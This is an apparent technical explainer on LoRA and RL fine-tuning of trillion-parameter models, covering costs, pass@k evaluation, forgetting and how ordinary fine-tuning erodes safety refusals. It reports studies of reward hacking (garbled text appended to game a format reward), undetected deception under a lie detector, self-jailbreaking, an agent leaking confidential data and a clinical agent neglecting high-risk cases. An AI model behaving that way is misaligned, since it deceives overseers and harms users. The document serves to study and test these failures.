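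Ring-1T scored 93.4 per cent on AIME 2025. It also reached silver-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving four problems and partly proving another without using code or outside solvers. These scores reflect the combined effect of all the training stages. Training Ring-1T showed that full-parameter RL can run stably on a trillion-parameter model, but without a LoRA adapter trained on the same data, nobody can tell how much performance LoRA would have lost. The Ling Team compared IcePop with other corrections on a far smaller model, with 16.8 billion parameters.

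### Mind Lab's runs

According to Cheng, Mind Lab's December 2025 run on K2 came close to the results of full-parameter training. *MinT* offers more modest evidence, a rising reward curve on Countdown, a game in which the model combines a few given numbers to reach a target. K2 could surely do the arithmetic already, so the run shows that the whole cycle of sampling, updating and reloading works on a trillion-parameter model, but not that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on harder work.

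The company's run on Qwen3-235B-A22B used a harder test, AIME 2024, on which accuracy peaked at 96.7 per cent, or 29 of 30 problems. The run used 32 A800 GPUs for training and 16 more for sampling. Accuracy was noisy, so the peak overstates the typical result, but it still rose well above its starting point. Mind Lab also trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.1 to build user interfaces. Over 40 steps of 256 answers each, the average reward rose from about 0.21 to 0.27.

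Mind Lab later released Macaron-V1, which adds four adapters to GLM-5.2, one each for chat, agents, coding and interface design. Each adapter has about a billion parameters. In the company's own tests, Macaron-V1 scored highest on six of twelve benchmarks. Cheng reports that the company chose several adapters because one could not improve all of the model's skills.

### Kimi K3 in twelve hours

In July 2026, the developers of SGLang and the training framework Miles ran LoRA RL on Kimi K3, the largest model anyone had reported training this way. The run took 12 hours on 64 GB300 GPUs and trained a rank-32 adapter with GRPO on maths problems. The trainer and the sampler took turns on the same GPUs, because running both at once would have needed about 380 GiB per GPU and each has 277 GiB. Each of the 60 steps used 64 answers of up to 4,096 tokens. K3 solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems before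 training and 23 after it.

The test has only thirty problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. Luck is still unlikely to explain the whole gain. If ten problems went from wrong to right and none went the other way, the chance that ten random changes would all be improvements is about one in a thousand.

The token limit is a bigger problem. A correct solution that runs past 4,096 tokens counts as a miss, and K3 tends to reason at length, which is why Fireworks trained Ember-1 to shorten that reasoning. A model with K3's abilities would normally solve far more than 13 of these problems. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved 29, and Ring-1T scored above 93 per cent on the following year's exam with sixteen times as many tokens allowed in training. The limit therefore probably caused many of K3's early misses by cutting solutions off. Training used the same limit, so it also rewarded the model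 for finishing sooner.

The small amount of feedback also fits this explanation. Sixty steps of 64 answers make 3,840 answers, which carry at most 3,840 bits of information if each is graded only right or wrong. That could be enough to teach K3 to be brief, but it's very little for teaching new mathematics. Testing both versions with a limit of at least 32,000 tokens, and reporting how many answers reached it, would separate the two effects.

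The run is more convincing as a test of the system. The divergence between trainer and sampler stayed at about 0.002 throughout, with no sign of the compounding growth that the Ling Team described, though such growth had little time to appear in 60 steps at a low learning rate. The score was also still rising when the 12 hours ran out.

In a full fine-tune of K3 at Applied Compute, Feng and Bertoncini trained a coding agent for 50 steps in under a day. It matched the performance that a model of about 300 billion parameters had taken several days to reach. This is only a partial comparison because they didn't test LoRA on the same task. Applied Compute also sells K3 fine-tuning.

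### The price of hosted training

Few users need to assemble this hardware themselves. Thinking Machines Lab opened its training service to everyone in December 2025 and added the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking the same day, as it announced in *Tinker*. Customers write the training loop and supply the data and rewards, while the company runs the GPUs.

Fireworks offers a similar service and charges separately for reading prompts, writing answers and training on them. Its current prices per million tokens include:

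| Model | Reading prompts | Writing answers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | $10.87 | $27.11 | $32.55 |
| Muse Spark Open | $6.19 | $15.48 | $18.58 |
| GLM-5.3 | $4.86 | $12.15 | $14.58 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $0.60 | $3.60 | $4.98 |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | $0.45 | $1.34 | $2.14 |

Repeated prompt text costs 80 per cent less, which matters for agents that reread a long history at each turn. Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* also lists a trial service for running its 975-billion-parameter model Inkling after training, at $1.00 per million tokens read and $4.05 per million written.

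In July 2026, Fireworks' *Make Kimi K3 Yours* put the cost of a small RL run on K3 at about $65 for roughly 20 steps and 860,000 training tokens. In the company's own examples, K3 went from about 80 per cent of the available reward on Countdown to nearly all of it within ten steps. In Frozen Lake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes, it went from reaching the goal about half the time to almost always. Both tasks are simple, and the company presents them as cases of learning a goal rather than new facts. Fireworks recommends full fine-tuning for broader changes, such as learning a new language or many unrelated tasks at once.

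Shared services can be much cheaper than renting a cluster. The K3 maths run used 768 GPU-hours, which would cost about $15,400 at Fireworks' rate of $20 an hour for a GB300. Its 3,840 answers contained at most 15.7 million tokens. Generating and training on that many tokens would cost about $940 at the per-token prices, plus a little for prompts and testing. Together, the run's 64 GPUs produced fewer than 400 training tokens a second, so they must have been idle or running inefficiently for much of the 12 hours.

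A shared service can fill that idle time with other customers' jobs. When Mind Lab ran three RL jobs at once on a shared base model, they finished 1.77 times as fast as when run one after another on Qwen3-4B, and 1.45 times as fast on the 30-billion-parameter model, with no increase in peak memory. Finished adapters can share an engine too. Mind Lab built a catalogue of a million rank-1 adapters for the 30-billion-parameter model, and one four-GPU engine could keep several hundred of them ready for quick use and run 64 in a single batch. *Macaron-V1* makes clear that the million adapters were files the system could find and load, not separately trained models.

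Answer length affects the cost as much as model size does. At the K3 prices, one step of the July maths run would cost at most $16, while a step as large as Ring-1T's, with every answer at its full length, would cost about $15,000.

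## Judging what the training has taught

Fine-tuning can change the style or format of a model's answers, make the model more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, give it a new skill, or teach it new facts. All four can raise a test score, so a higher score doesn't show which one happened. The difference matters because there are easier ways to get some of these gains. A better prompt can often fix the format, and extra attempts can make up for low reliability if there is a way to check the answers, but neither will supply a fact the model never had.

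### Style and format

Adapters have changed style even on the largest models. For *jokegen2-1t-rl*, the developer sdan used RL to train a LoRA adapter for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking to write jokes, which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged. The release gives no scores for the model before RL, so it does not show whether the jokes improved. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used supervised LoRA and RL to shape how honestly Llama models answered. With a lie detector that caught 99 per cent of lies, undetected deception was 14 per cent at 405 billion parameters, compared with 34 per cent at 1 billion.

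Learning the expected answer format can raise a model's score without improving its ability. Many maths benchmarks accept an answer only if it appears in a box in the expected place. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accepted a match in any box in the response, and the 7-billion-parameter model's score before RL training rose on every benchmark. So part of what RL usually teaches is where to put the answer.

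Some base models also fail to end their answers. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found that Qwen2.5 1.5B left 78 per cent of its answers unfinished at a limit of 8,000 tokens, and raising the limit to 32,000 barely helped. General-purpose base models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters left at most 2 per cent unfinished. Training that taught the 1.5B model only how to end an answer could look like a large gain in mathematics.

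### Reliability and pass@k

Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k .$$

A model that solves every problem 10 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 10 per cent and a pass@64 of $1 - 0.9^{64}$, or about 99.9 per cent. If RL raises its success rate to 60 per cent, pass@1 becomes six times as high, but pass@64 can barely rise. The model is then far more reliable, but it doesn't solve any problem that was out of reach before.

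Another model might always solve a tenth of the problems and never solve the rest. Its pass@1 is also 10 per cent, but its pass@64 is no higher, and only new skills or facts could raise either.

Making exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

for each problem. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. One correct answer in 256 attempts gives an estimated pass@64 of 25 per cent.

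Guessing inflates pass@k when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64 per cent of the time. Unit tests for code are much harder to pass by luck.

### The case that RL only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of 7 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after RL. The RL-trained models did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without RL led its RL-trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

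Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. On a run of 51 coding problems, another 7-billion-parameter model solved one new problem after RL but no longer solved four that it had solved before. To check for lucky guesses, the team read each model's solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. The base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25.

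The team also followed one GRPO run on Qwen2.5 7B:

| Steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, reliability rose by 15 points and pass@256 hardly moved. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when the model was improving mainly on its training problems. The run had only 2,000 of these and, at 128 per step, went through them about 29 times. Chen, Zheng and colleagues found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter maths model. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through 7,500 problems, pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6. Much of the narrowing therefore comes from training too long on too few problems.

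*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* gives an example of RL eliminating a rare correct solution. The problem calls for a bound from Chebyshev's inequality, which Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B found in 1 of 256 attempts. Supervised training on verified solutions raised that count to 39. After each of four versions of GRPO, the count was zero, and more than 80 per cent of the answers used the same wrong approximation. A solution with a 1-in-256 chance appears in only 3 per cent of groups of eight attempts, so RL can seldom reward it.

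Yue and colleagues go further and argue that the base model already contains every line of reasoning that the trained model uses. Their direct evidence is thin, because they showed that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers on just two AIME problems, with 16 answers to each. Their comparison with distillation (here, supervised training on a stronger model's solutions) is more persuasive. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions clearly beat its base model at every k.

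### Evidence that RL can add abilities

One reply is that RL needs to run for longer. According to *BroRL* (2025) and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), ProRL (2025) extended training to thousands of steps and reported that models went beyond what their base could do. *BroRL* adds more rollouts per prompt, which makes rare successes more likely to appear. The answer that the model finds once in 256 attempts would appear at least once in 63 per cent of groups of 256. Extra steps can't be sufficient by themselves, though, since they lowered pass@256 in the table above.

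Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that a model trained with ordinary RL solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. Some of these gains could be sampling luck, because a model that solves a problem 0.2 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of failing it 256 times in a row. Luck is a less likely explanation for their second experiment, in which they trained only on problems where all eight rollouts were wrong, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so it would have learned nothing from eight wrong answers. The team skipped that subtraction and gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so training made the usual mistakes less likely and left more probability for other answers.

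Stopping a training run too early can make it seem that RL can't teach a task when it can. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model initially never fully solved a family of tasks, however many attempts it had. The researchers first rewarded it for each test it passed, then only for complete solutions. Its success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 steps, then rose rapidly to nearly 100 per cent.

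Training on a few of a teacher's solutions before reinforcement learning can also extend what a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) picked 20 problems at or just past the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran GRPO. After three such rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base model across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Some of the gain came from the teacher, which fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

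Results on combining skills are mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which the second needed the answer to the first, then tested them on chains of three. A 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78.4 per cent over eight attempts, compared with 58.5 per cent after RL on single problems. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training on Countdown arithmetic puzzles also helped with puzzles that had more numbers and with expressions that had unfamiliar structures. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had learned two skills separately often couldn't combine them, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

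The only evidence at a trillion parameters comes from full-parameter RL. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained a base model with 63 billion active parameters on maths, using 320 H200 GPUs. Pass@1024 rose early in the run and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The team calls these phases discovery and sharpening, though I would not read too much into the word "discovery".

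The base model rarely reasoned step by step, so part of the early rise may have come just from learning to write out a full solution.

The two sides may partly disagree about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of finishing a long solution is the product of the chances of getting each step right. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each step of a 50-step problem right, an attempt succeeds about once in 70,000 tries, and 256 attempts have a 0.4 per cent chance of including a success. At 95 per cent per step, one attempt in 13 succeeds, and 256 attempts almost always include a success. The model has learned no new step, but for someone who uses it, solving a problem it almost always failed before is a new ability.

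### Agents and turn limits

Agents, which take many actions in a row, only partly fit this account. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained agents, mostly with 4 billion to 8 billion parameters, and RL raised pass@k above the base model's at every k they plotted. Yet the trained 4-billion-parameter model chose the better next action in only 47 per cent of matched situations in a coding task and 43 per cent in Frozen Lake. Its advantage appeared after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, it made the better next move about two thirds of the time and finished the coding task in 38.5 per cent of cases, against 22.9 per cent for the base model.

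Recovering from mistakes takes extra turns. With a tight limit on turns, the trained agents' lead shrank, and on some tasks it reversed. An agent that can't undo its actions, such as one that makes payments, may therefore gain much less from RL than its test score suggests.

### New facts

Supervised LoRA can teach facts, but it needs a lot of repetition. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes training rank-32 adapters on about two million tokens of synthetic documents to teach one or two key facts. Models typically scored 0 per cent on open questions about the facts before training and over 80 per cent after it. Repetition matters more than rank here. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), which also used synthetic documents, a rank-1 adapter worked well, but only after ten passes through the data.

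Learning many facts at once is harder. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025), an adapter learned 500 unfamiliar facts perfectly, but ten passes through the training data weren't enough to learn 3,000. Paraphrasing each fact sped up learning. The model also forgot some facts it had reliably known before.

RL improves recall in a different way, by making a model better at producing facts it already knows. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for correct short answers to factual questions, without any written reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B's score on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rose from 34.6 to 49.6 per cent. The researchers had removed every test question that asked for a fact in the training set, so the model must have known the answers before RL. Smaller models could usually produce the same facts before RL when given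 256 attempts, which supports this explanation.

The gains depended on how often a model could already produce the right answer. Before RL, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each question from each of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. Among the questions a model initially got wrong, RL fixed about 84 per cent of those whose right answer had appeared at least 65 times, 52 per cent of those where it had appeared 9 to 16 times, and 6 to 13 per cent of those where it had never appeared. The absence of a right answer doesn't prove that the model lacked the fact, since an answer with a 1 per cent chance would be missing from 128 samples 28 per cent of the time. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions, the models scored around 4 or 5 per cent before and after RL.

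Supervised training on the same questions barely changed scores on the untested facts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 30.2 per cent before training, 29.5 after supervised training and 46.4 after RL. A company that wants a model to answer questions about its new product catalogue should therefore train it on text about the catalogue, and use RL only if the model can already give the right answers but does so unreliably.

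### Forgetting

Training on one task can damage performance on others. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on code and maths, and found that LoRA learned less of the new task but lost less of the model's existing ability. Later work has qualified the finding about learning, since high-rank adapters nearly match full fine-tuning on datasets of ordinary size, but the finding about forgetting has held up better.

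Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared how the two methods change the weights. They split each weight matrix into patterns ordered by strength, as TinyLoRA does. After full fine-tuning, the strongest patterns still resemble those of the original matrix, but after LoRA, some of the strongest are new ones, which the researchers call intruder dimensions. When they weakened these dimensions after training, the model got better at predicting ordinary pretraining text and lost very little performance on the new task, so these dimensions were causing much of the forgetting.

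Intruder dimensions also accumulate when a model is fine-tuned with LoRA several times in a row, and such models tend to do worse. This is a reason to keep separate adapters for separate jobs, or to train one adapter on all the data, instead of merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. Full fine-tuning causes more forgetting overall, so the accumulation isn't a reason to prefer it.

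The training method also affects how much of its earlier ability a model keeps. For *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, trying dozens of settings for both supervised training and GRPO, a form of RL. At the same score on the new task, the RL models kept much more of their performance on six unrelated benchmarks than the supervised models did.

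The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model had moved on the new task itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi$ the trained one. This KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71 per cent in the language models.

In the image experiment, a small network had to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, and it could answer with any digit of the right kind. Shown a 4, the network already tends to output "4", which is correct, so RL leaves that tendency alone. A supervised label might be "8", which is just as correct but forces the network to change. RL trains the network on answers it already gives, so it tends to find a solution close to the original network.

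Supervised training can forget as little as RL. It forgot less than RL when the researchers chose labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible, and it matched RL when trained on an RL-trained model's answers. People who can't afford RL may therefore be able to reduce forgetting by choosing example answers close to what the model would have written anyway. The researchers tested the KL-minimizing labels only on the small image network, so this advice is less certain for language models.

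### How a run misleads its owner

A test is contaminated if the model has already trained on its questions or on close copies of them. Searching for identical text misses rewordings, so Yang and colleagues first looked for training questions similar in meaning to the test questions, then had a model decide whether each pair asked for the same fact. Owners can run this check on their own data but seldom on the pretraining data. Newer tests are less likely to be contaminated, but they may differ in difficulty. After its first stage of RL, the trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* scored 89 per cent on AIME 2024 and 83 to 84 per cent on the 2025 and 2026 exams. The higher 2024 score could be due to contamination or to an easier exam.

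Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing what its designer wanted. When Tang and colleagues trained a 104-billion-parameter model with a loose rule for answer format, the model began adding endless garbled text after the answer. They fixed this by giving credit only to responses that stopped properly. The joke adapter needed a similar rule, because without one the model would have learned to end every joke with a sign of laughter. Cases like these are easy to spot by reading the output, but subtler ones can raise both the reward and the test score if the same judge produces both.

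Yang and colleagues used the same judge for training and evaluation, and compared its verdicts with people's on 200 answers. Agreement rose from 89 per cent before RL to 95 per cent after it. If the model had learned to fool the judge, agreement should have fallen. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, though a sample of 200 could easily miss an error that occurs 1 per cent of the time.

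Answer length can change a score without a change in ability. The final version of the *Ring-Zero* model scored 69 per cent on AIME 2026 in its shortest mode, which averaged about 2,400 tokens, and 91 per cent in its medium mode, which averaged about 8,100. A training run that shortens answers can therefore gain many points under a tight token limit. Runs can also lengthen answers with little benefit. On the 104-billion-parameter model, increasing the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled answer length but barely raised the reward. Answers grew longer even on easy questions the model already got right.

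Judges also prefer some styles of writing to others. Tang and colleagues had a model compare their system's reasoning with that of four rivals on 90 AIME problems, and it usually found theirs easier to follow. Their system often writes headings such as "Step 1", which may appeal to a judge whether or not they help a reader. Presentation is less likely to affect the result of a second test, in which the team fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 100,000 of their system's solutions. The fine-tuned model scored 74.5 per cent, against 70.0 for a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

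### A test plan

The owner should set aside the test problems before training and fix the prompt, the grader and the limits on tokens and turns. The limits should match those the model will face in use. About 1,000 problems is a good target. With that many, there is only a 5 per cent chance that the measured score exceeds the true one by more than 4 points. With 100 problems, that margin is 12 points.

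Theoretical guarantees are not a good substitute for testing on held-out problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves a guarantee about performance on new problems that needs only the training problems. Its margin is roughly $\sqrt{C \ln 2 / 2m}$, where $C$ is the size of the compressed adapter in bits and $m$ is the number of training problems. For a 208-bit adapter and 7,500 problems, that is about 10 points. For an ordinary adapter with millions of parameters, the margin is far more than 100 points, so the guarantee is empty.

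An evaluation should run the same test on the original model and the trained model under the same conditions, then retest the original with a few worked examples in the prompt and a lenient grader. If the original's second score is close to the trained model's score, the training mostly taught format.

Running both models 64 times on each problem gives pass@1 and pass@64. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting the problems the base model solved and the trained model lost. Suppose that, out of 1,000 problems, the trained model gains 40 and loses 20. The net gain is only 2 percentage points, but a gap that large would appear only about 1 per cent of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The 40 gained problems are where to look for new skills, and giving the base model several hundred more attempts at them will show how many it could already solve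 occasionally.

Telling a real gain from a lucky run takes at least three training runs with different random seeds. Drawing more answers from one trained model is no substitute. Tang and colleagues ran each test 64 times and averaged the results, which removes most of the sampling noise but doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. If three large runs cost too much, repeating the experiment on a smaller model of the same family gives at least a rough idea of that variation.

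Finally, both models should be tested on tasks unrelated to the training. Shenfeld and colleagues used HellaSwag and Winogrande for common sense, MMLU for general knowledge, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, IFEval for following instructions and HumanEval for code. The KL divergence on the new task takes less compute to measure and can serve as an early warning between full tests. If it keeps rising after the held-out score has levelled off, an earlier checkpoint is probably the better model. None of the six benchmarks measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests, so that needs a separate test.

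## Checking whether ordinary fine-tuning has weakened safety behaviour

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests, even when the developer doesn't intend it. In studies of models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, the effect ranges from no measurable change to the loss of most refusals. Training settings seem to matter about as much as the data, so a developer can't know the effect without testing the model before and after fine-tuning.

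### What to measure

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. Many papers instead report the attack success rate, the share that get an unsafe answer, and use this name even when nobody is attacking the model. Software can sort the answers by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", or a second model can read and judge them.

StrongREJECT also measures how useful a harmful answer would be. It consists of 313 harmful prompts and a grading scheme. A judge model decides whether an answer refuses, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. The score for one answer is

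$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0, a detailed and convincing answer scores 1, and an answer with ratings of 2 and 3 scores 0.375. Some papers use the same prompts with a different scale. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, rated harmfulness from 1 to 5 and set the bar for an unsafe answer at 2, so nobody should compare their percentages directly with StrongREJECT scores.

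A model should also answer harmless requests that only sound dangerous. XSTest, a common test of this, has 250 such questions and 200 unsafe ones. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that a model should explain how to shoot a photo but not how to shoot a person.

Agents need separate tests because they can do harm without writing anything objectionable. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (Hahm, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that used websites and agents that wrote and ran code. For each agent, the study counted the harmless tasks completed, the harmful tasks completed and the harmful tasks refused.

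### How the refusal rate misleads

The invented numbers below describe one model and three fine-tuned versions of it.

| | Refuses harmful requests | Average score of the harmful answers it gives | StrongREJECT score overall | Refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 5% |
| Version A | 90% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 5% |
| Version B | 70% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 5% |
| Version C | 99% | 0.4 | 0.004 | 45% |

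Version A refuses as often as the original, but it is more capable, so its harmful answers are much more useful. Version B refuses far less often, but its answers are so poor that it does slightly less harm, perhaps because the training damaged its general ability. Version C looks the safest on harmful requests, but it also refuses to help nearly half of its legitimate users.

Hahm and colleagues tested a Qwen2.5 7B agent on harmful web tasks before and after training it on harmless ones. Their percentages fit a set of 63 harmful tasks. Before training, the agent refused 2, completed 9 and failed at the other 52. After training, it refused 8 and completed 36. Although it refused four times as many harmful tasks, it also completed four times as many, because it had learned to use websites.

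An average can also hide losses on some prompts. Listing the prompts whose results changed, as in the test plan for new skills, reveals these losses. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) argues that developers should limit how many prompts get worse, not just the average loss. Small tests can also miss rare failures. A model that gives no harmful answers to 313 prompts could still give them to nearly 1 per cent of similar prompts.

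### Harmless data and harmful answers

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the first clear account of the problem in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful prompts whose answers got the worst rating from a GPT-4 judge rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. When they trained the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same data, the share rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent. Training on Dolly, another public dataset, weakened safety slightly less in both models. The effect varied by type of harm, with malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning among the weakest areas, so a test on one kind of harm can miss a loss in another.

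Agent training has a similar effect. When Hahm and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless web tasks, its success rate on such tasks rose from 2 to 22 per cent. The share of harmful tasks it completed also rose, from 24 to 62 per cent, and its refusals fell from 32 to 8 per cent. As with Qwen, the model completed more harmful tasks partly because it had become more skilled, but that doesn't explain the fall in refusals.

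*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) provides the best evidence on a larger model. Dixit trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.3 70B on about 1,000 synthetic examples of harmless tool use. In a test where an agent has a chance to leak confidential information, the original model leaked in 4.6 per cent of runs and the trained one in 15.5 per cent. The rate was 11.0 per cent when a different model had written the examples, and 7.3 per cent with a public tool-use dataset. Scores on four general safety benchmarks fell by similar amounts in every case, so they did not reveal these differences. The leak rates come from 1,000 runs of a single scenario, so they are precise for that scenario but weak evidence about others.

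Fine-tuning doesn't always weaken safety behaviour, however. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B on three public datasets. The share of unsafe answers reached 16 per cent after training on Dolly and 18 per cent after Alpaca, but stayed at zero after 15,000 examples from ORCA. ORCA was slightly more similar to safety data than the other two, but the similarity was so low that the team doubts it explains the result.

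### LoRA compared with full fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) trained two models on harmless Alpaca examples and measured the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

| | Before | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning | 6% | 75% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 6% | 2% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full fine-tuning | 7% | 64% | 58% |
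| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 7% | 5% | 9% |

The table doesn't show which method loses more safety for the same amount of learning. LoRA looks far safer in it, but the full fine-tuning runs were unusually destructive and the 100-example LoRA run was mild. Full fine-tuning cut Llama's score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 69 to 55 per cent after 100 examples and to 28 per cent after 5,000, barely above the 25 per cent that guessing would give. With LoRA the score stayed at 65 or above. The 100-example LoRA run also lasted only about 20 steps, which gave $B$ little time to grow. The rise to 45 per cent on Llama is more useful to someone planning a real LoRA run.

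Zong and colleagues found the opposite ranking for LLaVA, a family of language models further trained to understand images. The underlying 7-billion-parameter language model answered 3.3 per cent of harmful text prompts. After image training, this rose to 6.5 per cent with full fine-tuning and 10.6 per cent with LoRA. The order was the same for the 13-billion-parameter version. The training data contained at least 247 harmful examples. After the team removed them, the two methods were nearly level on the smaller model, at 5.8 and 6.0 per cent. The team suspects that LoRA picks up a small number of harmful examples more readily than full fine-tuning does.

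LoRA probably protects safety behaviour when it changes the model less than full fine-tuning would, just as it protects other abilities. A developer who tunes the learning rate until LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning may not get that protection.

### Supervised training compared with RL

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters before and after training on maths or code. RL on problems with checkable answers lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3 points on average. Supervised training on worked reasoning raised it by 25 points.

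They also offer a theoretical reason. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal result of RL is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{g(y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $g(y)$ is the chance that an answer of type $y$ earns the reward. RL makes rewarded answers more likely in proportion to how likely they already were. If being correct has nothing to do with being safe, the share of safe answers stays the same. The formula treats each prompt separately, though. A real run on maths problems changes weights that the model also uses for harmful requests, and the proof doesn't cover that spillover.

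The average also combines very different cases. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had little safety training to lose, gave harmful answers to 63 per cent of the prompts in the largest test set, and RL lowered this to 38 per cent in one run and 53 in another. In the safety-trained 32-billion-parameter model, RL raised the rate from 9.9 to 15.7 per cent, too large a rise to be explained by chance in the choice of prompts. Two supervised versions of the same model reached 28 and 50 per cent. RL therefore did some damage, but much less than supervised training. The two methods used different data, which may account for part of the gap.

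Yong and Bach's results differ more sharply from Cho's. They tested reasoning models of 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Before reasoning training, the models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5 per cent of the StrongREJECT prompts. Afterwards they gave unsafe answers to between 60 and 95 per cent, and this included models trained only by RL. Some of the difference from Cho's results arises because Yong and Bach set a low threshold for counting an answer as unsafe. The RL runs also differed in length and data. Nobody has yet run both tests on the same models.

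Limited evidence suggests that RL's effect on safety depends on the starting model and the reward. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), two versions of a model refused 89.5 and 88.2 per cent of harmful requests before GRPO training on the Countdown number game. Both refused less afterwards, but the second version's refusal rate fell far less because its late pretraining data had included text about safety. A high refusal rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee a high rate afterwards.

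The other case is an agent that decides whether to renew prescriptions. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), supervised training first taught the agent to ask careful questions, which raised its score on high-risk cases from 0.151 to 0.195. GRPO then taught it to ask fewer questions, which raised its overall score from 0.318 to 0.431 but lowered its high-risk score to 0.032. Most cases were harmless, so the average reward favoured speed. Anyone using RL for a similar task should track the score on high-risk cases separately.

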